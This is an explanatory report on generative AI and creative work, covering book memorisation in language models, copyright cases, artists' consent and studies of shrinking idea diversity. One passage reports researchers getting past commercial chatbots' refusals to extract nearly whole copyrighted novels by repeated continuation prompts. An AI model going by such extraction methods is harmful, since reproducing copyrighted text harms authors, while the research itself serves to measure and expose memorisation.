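Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of two novels is made up of passages the team could extract with a probability of at least 1%.

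| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The developers trained all three models on Books3, so a model can learn from a book without memorising much of it. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is one of the writers who sued Meta, but these figures give little support to a complaint that Llama can reproduce the novel.

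Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but this average hides the extremes. A company can honestly cite it as evidence that memorisation is rare, but it won't reassure a novelist whose whole book the model has memorised.

Popular books are more at risk, partly because extracts from them appear widely online, but the model matters too. The team could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% from a DeepSeek model and 6% from a Qwen model of similar size. Prompt length also matters. The team could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with the standard prompt, and nearly 80% with prompts 16 times as long.

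Nobody could use this test to read a book for free, because every prompt comes from the book itself. Cooper and colleagues therefore also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few characters of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They call this an extreme case, unlike the results for most of the books they tested.

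### Commercial chatbots can do it too

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text and often filter the output as well. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether four commercial models would reproduce books anyway. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, and the team had to get past their safeguards. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

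| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage, in words | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model, so the scores are not a ranking. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and it may have memorised more than it produced.

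Results for the other books were mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most tests on books still in copyright yielded 10% or less. None of the four models got beyond the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel. Since the team mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, the results for a typical novel would probably be lower. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words.

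The experiment shows that a refusal is poor evidence that a model has not memorised a book. It can't show how newer models behave.

### A dispute over fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller set of examples, which a writer might use to make a model sound like a particular author. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full scenes. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books not used in the fine-tuning. In one set of tests, they fine-tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's books and tested them on books by 32 other authors.

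The team reports that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single passages of more than 460 words. In September 2026, Cooper called the method behind the 85–90% figure invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper co-wrote the studies of open-weight models and commercial chatbots, and responded partly because people involved in lawsuits wanted to cite the fine-tuning results.

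Cooper accepts that the longest passages are real extraction and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text, but objects to the percentages, which count any match of five or more words, when the usual minimum is about 37. Anyone could write a phrase such as "two cups on the table". The team also generated 100 versions of every scene and counted a word as reproduced if it was part of a match in any of them. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported share was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to expand.

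The summaries may also have revealed the answers. If a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a competent model may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised anything. Liu and colleagues removed five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't catch words the model has rearranged.

One version of Liu and colleagues' paper reports that, in the tests on other authors' books, the models reproduced an average of 48.5% of each book by the five-word measure. Matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of that, and passages of 50 words or more made up 5.6%, which works out to less than 3% of the average book. GPT-4o, though, reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words.

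The team also compared the models' output with unrelated books and found that chance matches covered 11% of them. That is well below 48.5%, but the comparison doesn't address Cooper's point about the summaries, because a summary of one book reveals little about another. A better control would use summaries of new books that the models could not have memorised. Cooper is right that the headline percentages are inflated, but the long passages still show that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce a great deal of some books.

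They also suggest a risk for writers who fine-tune a model to imitate an author. About 40% of the copied passages longer than 20 words that GPT-4o produced came from a different part of the book than the prompt described. A user could ask for an original scene and get an existing one from elsewhere in the author's work.

### Image generators

Image generators can also reproduce works from their training data. For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. An automatic comparison found near-copies of 94 of the pictures, or about 1 in 3,700. Copying was most common for pictures that appeared at least 100 times in the training data. The cover of Haughton's *A Bit Lost* appears 88 times in one dataset, which is close to that number.

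An illustrator's own prompt is unlikely to match the caption of a heavily duplicated picture, so this kind of copying should be rarer in ordinary use. But the researchers counted only near-copies of whole pictures, not the borrowed characters and imitated styles that many illustrators complain about. The model also dates from 2022, so the figure is weak evidence about today's image generators.

### Generated stories that repeat one another

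A language model can keep producing the same plot without copying any particular book. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that ending. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

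The team measured this repetition by cutting stories off at various points and having a model continue them many times. They then used GPT-4 to check how often each event in the original story recurred in the continuations, ignoring details such as names. Across 100 stories and television plots, events in the generated versions often recurred, even when a different model wrote the continuation, while events in the human versions rarely did.

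Later models still have this problem. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that two thirds of about 20,000 generated stories contained some combination of a lighthouse, a keeper and a character called Elias. More than half of the stories by Claude were called "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories by ten models and by people. At most 17% of any model's stories were judged closer to a human story than to another generated one.

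A plagiarism checker would not flag most of these stories, because the wording differs. But two novelists who each accept a model's suggestion could publish the same plot twist, and each might suspect the other of stealing it.

### How often does ordinary use produce copied text?

Most writers who use AI aren't trying to make it reproduce a book like *Harry Potter*. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) provides the most direct evidence on how much existing text appears in the output they get. Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary requests, such as to write a short story, a film review or a tutorial. They then searched a large collection of web pages for any string of at least 50 characters (about eight words) from the output.

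On average, such strings made up between 7% and 15% of a model's output. Factual explanations had at least three times as much matching text as fiction and other creative writing. Half of the stories the models wrote from prompts on a Reddit writing forum contained no match, but on average the models' stories still had more matching text than stories people wrote from the same prompts. Many of the matches were probably stock phrases, since eight words is well below the length usually used as the standard for extraction.

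Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of outputs contained a 100-character match, and about 0.01% contained a 1,000-character match, roughly a long paragraph. But the chance of getting a copied paragraph grows with use. If a writer gets 5,000 responses a year and each has a 0.01% chance of containing one, the chance of at least one that year is 39%. This probably overstates the risk for a novelist, because the 0.01% includes factual writing.

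Liu and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o before fine-tuning also suggest that long copied passages are uncommon in fiction. The researchers gave the model detailed summaries of passages from the 81 books and told it to imitate their authors. This is more encouragement to copy than most writers would give, but the model never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words.

These results are reassuring, but they are few and come from models released in 2024. Aerni and colleagues searched only public web pages collected up to March 2022, so they would have missed a paragraph copied from a novel that was never online. Illustrators have even less evidence, since the Stable Diffusion test started from the captions of existing pictures.

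### What a writer can check

The simplest check is to search the web for distinctive phrases from the generated text, but such a search can easily miss copied passages. Liu and colleagues took the 50 longest passages that the fine-tuned models had copied from each book and looked for them in two huge collections of web text. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the team ignored capitals and punctuation. It is therefore better to search for several short, unusual phrases than to paste in a whole paragraph, and to also try a service that searches inside books.

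Another check is to run the same request again. A passage that comes back word for word may be memorised or a cliché, and either is a good reason to cut it. A passage with a 10% chance of appearing each time has a 65% chance of reappearing in ten more tries, but one with a 1% chance probably won't reappear.

Aerni and colleagues found that prompting models to be creative reduced the average amount of text that matched existing writing but did not prevent the occasional very long copy. Rewriting everything in one's own words, as Anthony Horowitz does, removes copied sentences but can leave a borrowed plot.

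Illustrators can run a reverse image search, which may find a near-copy of a whole picture if the original is online. The search is much less likely to find a figure taken from one corner of a painting, and illustrators cannot use it to determine whether a picture imitates another artist's style too closely.

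## Is training on artists' work without permission a wrong in itself?

An illustrator whose pictures a developer used without asking has a complaint even if the model never outputs anything like them. One American judge separated training from output in an early ruling. Richard Kadrey and other authors had sued Meta over its Llama models in 2023, arguing that all of Llama's output was an infringing adaptation of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed that claim and several others. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks such lawsuits, he left only the claim that Meta had infringed copyright by copying the books to train the model.

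Copyright law can settle only part of this question. A novelist may be right to feel wronged even if a judge finds the copying legal, just as breaking a promise to a friend can be wrong even though it is usually legal.

### Consent, credit and compensation

Campaigners often demand consent, credit and compensation, or the "3 Cs". Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, trace the phrase to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 in connection with Indigenous peoples' cultural property. The researchers interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers for about an hour each to find out what creative workers want.

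All 20 wanted payment if a developer trained a model on their work, and almost all wanted to be asked first. The exceptions were employees who said their company owned whatever they made at work. But being asked does little for people who aren't in a position to refuse. One software engineer at a large company said of its managers, "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". People may also change their minds after consenting. Another engineer was fairly comfortable with training while the tools were weak, but would be "a lot more reluctant" once they could threaten his job prospects. By then it might be too late, because a developer can't easily remove one person's work from a finished model.

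The interviewees disagreed about credit. Some wanted recognition, but a creative writer thought nobody would know her name anyway, and an engineer thought any credit belonged to her employer. Others didn't want their names attached to output they couldn't control. A product designer imagined a far-right group making images with a model trained on his work, and said, "I just wouldn't have any control over it." A credit normally tells people who made a picture, but on a generated picture it could name thousands of artists who had no part in making it and might hate it.

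Kyi and colleagues connect the demands for consent and payment with John Locke's theory that people are entitled to the fruits of their labour. Locke's theory doesn't support a demand for credit, but the French tradition of *droit d'auteur* does, because it stresses the personal connection between creators and their work and gives them a moral right to be named. Some interviewees felt a similar connection. The product designer didn't much mind a model learning from designs he made for his employer, but he would never want anyone to profit from his personal projects, an objection that paying him would not resolve.

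The 20 interviewees came from personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr, but Adobe's much larger survey also suggests that even regular AI users widely want developers to get consent.

### Is it the same as human learning?

Defenders of training reply that artists have always learned from published work without asking. A crime writer reads hundreds of thrillers, learns how they build suspense, and sells her own to the same readers. Nobody thinks she owes the other authors a fee. Copyright protects an author's wording but leaves ideas and general style free to use. If a model takes from a novel only what a reader takes, its developer has taken nothing that belonged to the author. Locke's theory doesn't refute this, because an author's right to the fruits of her labour has never covered everything people learn from her books.

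Two federal judges in California disagreed about this analogy within two days in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too much competition. Chhabria replied in the Kadrey case that teaching children is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

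Models train on far more books than a person could read. Someone who reads a book a week for 60 years gets through about 3,100 books, and reading everything in the pirated collection Books3 would take about 63 such lifetimes. But removing one novel from a collection this large would barely change a model, so the novelist can hardly claim much of the model's value, although the authors as a group contributed a great deal. The size of the training data is therefore a better argument for a collective payment, like the ones music collecting societies distribute, than for a large payment to any one writer.

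The difference in output matters more. A student who learns to draw like Chris Haughton becomes, after years of practice, one more illustrator who has to earn a living. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) reports that DreamUp, an image generator on the art site DeviantArt, could make three pictures in a minute and cost less than ten cents per prompt. Artists have long had to accept competition from people who learned from them, but those people could not work as fast or charge as little.

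Competition with illustrators can't make training wrong in itself. If the objection is that generated pictures take illustrators' commissions, training a model that nobody uses commercially would be harmless, and a model trained only on out-of-copyright pictures would be as harmful as one trained without permission if it took the same commissions.

Payment makes the analogy with human learning more awkward for both sides. Readers usually buy books or borrow copies that a library has bought. The U.S. Copyright Office uses this point against the analogy, arguing that a student could not copy every book in a library and defend it as education. The analogy therefore doesn't justify piracy, but it does support training on books that the developer has bought. Buying them would be cheap. At an assumed $15 each, one copy of every book in Books3 would cost just under $3 million, and each author might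 get a royalty of a dollar or two. Few novelists would call that fair payment for helping to build a commercial product, but they get no more from a human reader who learns to write from their books.

Anyone can view the pictures that artists post publicly online without paying, so training on them avoids no purchase price. But human viewers often give something back. Lin notes that people on DeviantArt buy pictures and commission new ones, and that games and animation companies look there for artists to hire. A program that collects pictures for training does none of this.

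The analogy is a good reply to the claim that learning from published work always requires permission, but it is a poor defence of taking pirated copies. It also doesn't settle whether artists should share in the profits of a product that competes with them.

### How the courts have answered

Readers don't need permission under copyright law because reading a book makes no copy of it, but training involves copying files. In the United States, a developer without permission usually relies on fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for it. They are more likely to allow copying they consider "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose.

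In *Bartz*, Anthropic had bought and scanned many print books, but it had also downloaded millions from pirate websites. Alsup held that training Anthropic's model Claude on books and scanning purchased copies were both fair use, but that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then settled, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the $1.5 billion deal on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement pays about $3,000 per book, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, said in November that the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November.

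The $3,000 is for piracy, so a writer whose book Anthropic only bought and scanned gets nothing. Because the company settled, no appeals court will rule in this case on whether Alsup was right that the training was legal.

Meta also got books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria treated the downloading as part of the training instead of judging it separately. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, and they had produced no evidence of it. He ruled for Meta in June 2025, but the ruling covered only these thirteen authors, and he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Another author with good evidence of lost sales could therefore win a similar case.

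Chhabria did not decide in that ruling whether Meta had illegally shared the books with others while downloading them. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that in 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal the training decision, pointing to "divergent rulings" on the question. Other copyright owners have sued Meta. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that the first trial, in a case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, will start on 3 May 2027 unless the parties settle.

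Illustrators have waited longest for a ruling. Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and later added the video-generation company Runway. Their copyright claims are going ahead against all four companies, but the court has not decided whether the training was fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the next major hearing is on 29 September 2027, and there is no trial date.

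In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images also sued Stability AI, but it dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in the country. The High Court therefore never decided whether training on Getty's pictures would have been legal there. In November 2025 the court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, that Stable Diffusion itself was an infringing copy, because it found that the model did not store the pictures. Getty did win a limited trade mark claim over generated images that carried its watermarks. A year later Getty was asking the Court of Appeal to overturn the copyright decision, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

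A week after the High Court's ruling, a Munich court came to nearly the opposite conclusion about what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights were copies, and that ChatGPT infringed copyright again when it reproduced them. The evidence may partly explain the difference, since GEMA could show ChatGPT reproducing the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court did not hold that all training requires permission. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de.

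That month the same court went further in a case against the music generator Suno, barring the company from copying certain songs or using them to train its model without consent. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, but laut.de says the court has not made a final decision on payments. The ruling is open to appeal.

### What artists did when DeviantArt added a generator

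If artists object to unlicensed training, they may share less of their work. Lin tested this with data from DeviantArt, one of the companies that Andersen and the other artists are suing. DeviantArt launched DreamUp on 11 November 2022 and made all its members' art available for training by default. After protests, it reversed the default two days later.

Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 people who made jewellery, dolls, woodwork and other crafts, leaving out anyone who labelled work as AI-generated. The craft makers served as a control for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the whole site losing popularity. Compared with them, digital artists published 21% fewer works after the launch than before it. The average had been about 1.4 works a month, so this is roughly one fewer work every three months.

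The size of the fall is uncertain. Lin's result is consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 6% to 34%, and a second statistical method gives a fall of 12%, which could be due to chance. The data leave out artists who had already deleted their accounts, which probably makes the fall look smaller. Craft makers published slightly more after the launch, which makes the fall look larger.

A bigger doubt is whether training caused the fall, because Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had become widely available in the previous four months, and digital artists had more to fear from them than woodcarvers did. To check, Lin looked at 1,467 of the artists who also posted on Instagram. The digital artists among them showed no significant fall there, so they probably hadn't become discouraged and stopped making pictures. But they may have tired of DeviantArt for other reasons. Established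 members who used AI were publishing 55–60% more work than before, although Lin found no evidence that generated pictures drew attention away from other artists.

The comparison group also limits what the study can show about consent. DeviantArt had made the craft makers' photographs available for training too, so both groups had the same reason to object that they weren't asked. The difference between the groups is better evidence of how artists react to a tool that can imitate them.

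Lin cites a study by Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues that comes closer to isolating the effect of training. A stock-photo site released 25,000 images for AI research, and users whose photographs were included cut their new uploads by 40%. Other users of the site faced the same competition from image generators, so the fall is easier to attribute to the use of the photographs. Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists on the Chinese art site LOFTER published 40–50% fewer works after the site added a generator, and that the fall persisted after the site removed it.

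Lin found no sign that artists on DeviantArt were specifically holding back their best pictures. But if they keep sharing fewer pictures, other artists will have less to learn from. Unlicensed training would then hinder the human learning that its defenders compare it to.

### What could settle each part of the dispute

Appeal courts and legislators can settle the legal question, though the answer may differ between countries. In the United States, they will have to decide whether a pirated source can make otherwise legal training illegal, and how much evidence of lost sales an author needs. In Europe, they will have to decide whether a work memorised in a model counts as a copy. A legislature could also require licences, however the courts interpret existing law.

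An art site could test why artists withhold their work by running an experiment on new members. It could randomly assign them to three groups, whose work is never used for training, used without payment, or used with payment, then tell everyone the terms and compare how much each group posts. If payment brought uploads back to the level of the first group, the objection would seem to be mostly about money. If payment made little difference, consent would seem to matter more.

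No ruling or experiment can settle whether artists are morally entitled to a say in what others learn from their work. But people can work out why they object by imagining a developer that buys every book it uses and trains a model on them without the authors' permission. The model never reproduces a passage, and only historians can use it, to study how English has changed. People who see nothing wrong with this don't think unlicensed training is wrong in itself, so their objection to commercial tools must be about piracy, lost income or unshared profits. Anyone who still objects, as the product designer might if his personal projects were involved, believes artists should have a say even when they lose nothing.

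## Do the tools narrow the range of ideas?

Several experiments since 2024 have found that people who get ideas from a language model tend to produce work that is more alike, even when readers rate each piece more highly. Most of these experiments used short tasks and people who don't write for a living. How much variety is lost depends heavily on whether the person or the model supplies the idea.

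### How better stories can add up to less variety

Suppose five writers each have a different story idea that readers would rate 6 out of 10. A language model then offers all five writers the same new idea, which readers would rate 7.

| Writers who take the model's idea | Average rating | Different ideas in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3 |
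| 4 | 6.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 1 |

Taking the idea raises a writer's rating by a point whatever the others do, so all five have a reason to take it. If they all do, each story is better, but an editor who needs five for an anthology gets the same idea in all of them.

The example assumes that readers judge each story alone. Someone who has already read the same twist four times probably wouldn't give the fifth story a 7, so some of the gain could disappear once many writers use the same model. Experiments tend not to detect this because each rater reads only a small share of the stories.

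### Measuring how alike two texts are

Researchers usually measure variety as Agarwal and colleagues did, by using software called an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. Each vector can be pictured as an arrow. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

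A simple example uses vectors with only two numbers, one for how much a story is about the sea and one for how much it is about family. A sea story scores (5, 0), a family story (0, 5) and a story about a sailor's children (4, 3). The cosine for two stories is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their vectors' lengths. Each vector has a length of 5, so the sea story and the sailor story have a similarity of (5 × 4 + 0 × 3) ÷ 25, or 0.8. The sailor story and the family story score 0.6, and the sea story and the family story score 0. The average similarity is 0.47. Diversity is often defined as one minus that average, which is 0.53. If the writer of the family story wrote a second sailor story instead, with the same scores as the first, diversity would fall to 0.13.

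Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with such a plain meaning. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) used vectors of 512 numbers to compare ideas for products aimed at college students. An adjustable book holder was close to a laptop riser and far from a strap for attaching a water bottle to a backpack. Other researchers compare each text with the average of all the others in its group. Embedding models score the same texts differently, so a similarity of 0.4 may not mean the same thing in two studies.

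These scores reflect both a text's ideas and its wording. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that measured diversity rose slightly when a model revised generated stories, although it mostly reworded the same plots. To check for this problem, Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rephrase all 400 of their product ideas. At least 80% of the difference between human and AI ideas remained, so most of it came from substance rather than wording. Two stories with the same twist can also score as different if one is set in Venice and the other on Mars, and gibberish can score as highly diverse.

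### The story experiment behind the worry

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly chose whether each writer worked alone, could request one idea from GPT-4, or could request up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence story summary. Writers could not copy and paste the ideas or reword the request. Of those who could request ideas, 88% asked for at least one.

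Another 600 people rated about six stories each, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. Access to one idea raised scores for novelty by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Scores for usefulness, which covered how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Raters also enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more, though they didn't find them funnier. Writers with access to AI did not rate their own stories higher than the other writers rated theirs.

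Before writing, everyone took a creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible. People with low scores gained the most from AI. With access to five AI ideas, they produced stories that raters judged up to 26.6% better written, which brought them level with the high scorers. The high scorers' ratings hardly changed.

Doshi and Hauser then compared each story with the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each rise was about a tenth of that range. Stories by people with access to AI were also about 5% closer to the model's ideas than unassisted stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off.

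Because the study assigned access to AI at random, the AI's ideas very probably caused both the higher ratings and the greater similarity. But the design made similarity likely, because a three-sentence summary can determine most of an eight-sentence story, and everyone with the same topic sent the model the same request. A novelist who describes her own characters and asks how chapter 12 could end will receive suggestions that few other writers see.

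### What 28 studies show together

*Generative AI and Creativity*, a meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), pooled the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were less diverse (g = −0.86).

The number g lets researchers combine studies that use different scales. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. The result is adjusted slightly for small samples. If story ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a g of 0.27 means a gain of about 0.4 points. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 61% of people without it. By the same calculation, a g of −0.86 means the average AI-assisted idea would be less distinctive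 than about 81% of unassisted ones.

Each g depends on the ordinary spread of its own scale, so the loss doesn't necessarily matter three times as much as the gain. Because similarity scores can have a very narrow spread, a fall in diversity can be large in standard deviations but still hard for a reader to notice.

The diversity figure also comes from only four of the 28 studies, with 1,017 participants. Those four produced six results, two of them from Doshi and Hauser. Another of the four appears to have compared people's stories with stories by 60 language models, which would not show what happens when people write with AI. Without the most extreme result, the estimate shrinks to −0.66, which is still a clear fall in diversity.

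The gain in creativity is less certain, particularly for writers. For creative writing alone, Holzner and colleagues estimate it at 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across all tasks, laypeople gained a good deal (0.65), but participants from academia and business showed no clear gain. In the example of the five writers, each writer's story improved, although the stories became less varied. Skilled writers may lose that variety without writing better stories.

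### Good products and crowded ideas

Some studies compare people's work with the output of models working alone. These studies show how varied the models' suggestions are, but they can't show which ones a writer would accept.

Terwiesch and colleagues took 200 ideas for products costing $50 or less, which business students had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT, and compared them with 200 ideas from GPT-4. For half of its ideas, GPT-4 was first given examples of earlier successful ones. College-age consumers then said how likely they were to buy each product. The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas without examples and 49.3% for its ideas with examples. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

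The students' ideas were slightly more novel and much more varied, with an average similarity of 0.22, compared with 0.41 and 0.43 for the two sets from GPT-4. The students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that scored above the midpoint for both novelty and purchase probability. GPT-4's advantage was in familiar products that people wanted to buy, which is more useful to a company choosing one product than to a writer trying to surprise readers.

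Newer models also give less varied answers than people do. Azad and Baten (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on very short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*. They divided the diversity of each model's answers by the diversity of people's answers, so a score of 1 would mean equal variety. All nine scores, one for each model on each task, were below 1, and those for stories ranged from 0.37 to 0.49. When Azad and Baten compared plot summaries instead of the full prose, the story scores rose to between 0.51 and 0.59, so the sameness was partly in the plots and partly in the writing.

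The problem grows with the number of people using the same model. Azad and Baten estimate a user's chance of clashing with at least one other user as 1 − e^(−XΔ), where X is the number of other users and Δ is how much more alike the model's answers are than people's. For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ was 0.33, which gives a 28% chance of a clash with one other user and a 96% chance with ten. The formula treats a difference in similarity scores as a probability, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But it shows why a copywriter might run into clashes only once the rest of the agency uses the same model.

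### Does it help to start with your own idea?

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (March 2026), Dong and Yakura tested whether it matters who supplies the idea. They registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards. Their 644 participants invented metaphors for unpleasant experiences, such as sitting through their most boring class, and briefly explained each one. One group worked alone. Another saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing. A third wrote their own metaphors and then saw five suggested explanations.

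The table shows how similar the metaphors were to the others in their group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Speakers of other native languages | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI-supplied metaphors clearly reduced variety, while help with explanations made no significant difference. The second result is weaker than it looks, because writers who got help with explanations had already written their metaphors when the suggestions arrived. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, these writers' entries were also more alike than those written without AI, and no more varied than those of people who got AI-supplied metaphors. People who use AI only to polish their work may therefore keep their ideas but lose variety in how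 they express them, which should concern a poet more than a product designer.

Raters scored metaphors higher for aptness and explanation when the writers had received AI ideas. Scores for novelty and surprise rose only for native English speakers, and the weakest metaphors gained more than the best ones. Writers therefore have an incentive to use AI in the way that reduces variety most, although the most original writers have less to gain.

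Li and colleagues studied a longer process, in which 333 people and GPT-4 Turbo contributed to 427 versions of stories. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of comments and revision. Stories made entirely by people had a diversity score of about 0.53, compared with 0.19 for those made entirely by AI. Two AI stories from the same prompt were both about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

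Putting one person at a single stage of the AI process restored some of the variety, but how much depended on the stage. Final diversity was 0.36 when people wrote the plan and 0.40 when they did the revisions. It was only 0.28 when they wrote the draft from an AI plan, because the model's later revisions removed much of what they had added. When people only commented on drafts, diversity was 0.21, barely higher than with no people involved. This suggests that writers who leave the work to AI can't protect its variety just by giving feedback.

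Li and colleagues favour human planning because stories kept their high creativity ratings when people planned them, whereas human revision seemed to lower those ratings. But the differences in ratings between the stages were not statistically significant. Their results support having people plan or revise, and a writer can do both.

### When originality pays

Doshi and Hauser's participants earned nothing extra for originality, but novelists have a financial reason to be original, since publishers may reject a familiar plot. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether money changes how people use AI. They had 200 people write short stories and 400 write pitches for a digital camera. They randomly assigned who could chat freely with GPT-5 Mini and whether bonuses rewarded originality or technical quality.

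Among people who used AI for the camera pitches, the originality bonus increased variety on six of seven embedding measures. The story results were mostly similar but could have been due to chance. Even with the bonus, AI users produced less varied work than people writing alone. Their work also scored somewhat lower for technical quality.

People seeking originality still used AI but copied less of its text. In a typical pitch, 67% of the three-word phrases came from the model when the bonus rewarded originality, compared with 87% when it rewarded quality. Editing also made the texts more varied, regardless of the bonus. Across both studies, the model's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts on the embedding measures. In the story study, people who kept little AI text wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI, but these people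 chose to copy less, so they may have had more unusual ideas from the start.

Everyone in the story study had up to five minutes to plan without AI before writing. The AI users' stories were still more alike, so a few minutes of independent thought may not be enough to prevent this if the model then writes the draft. Experience with AI didn't help either, since people who had used it more tended to keep more of its text.

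### Do professionals' ideas narrow too?

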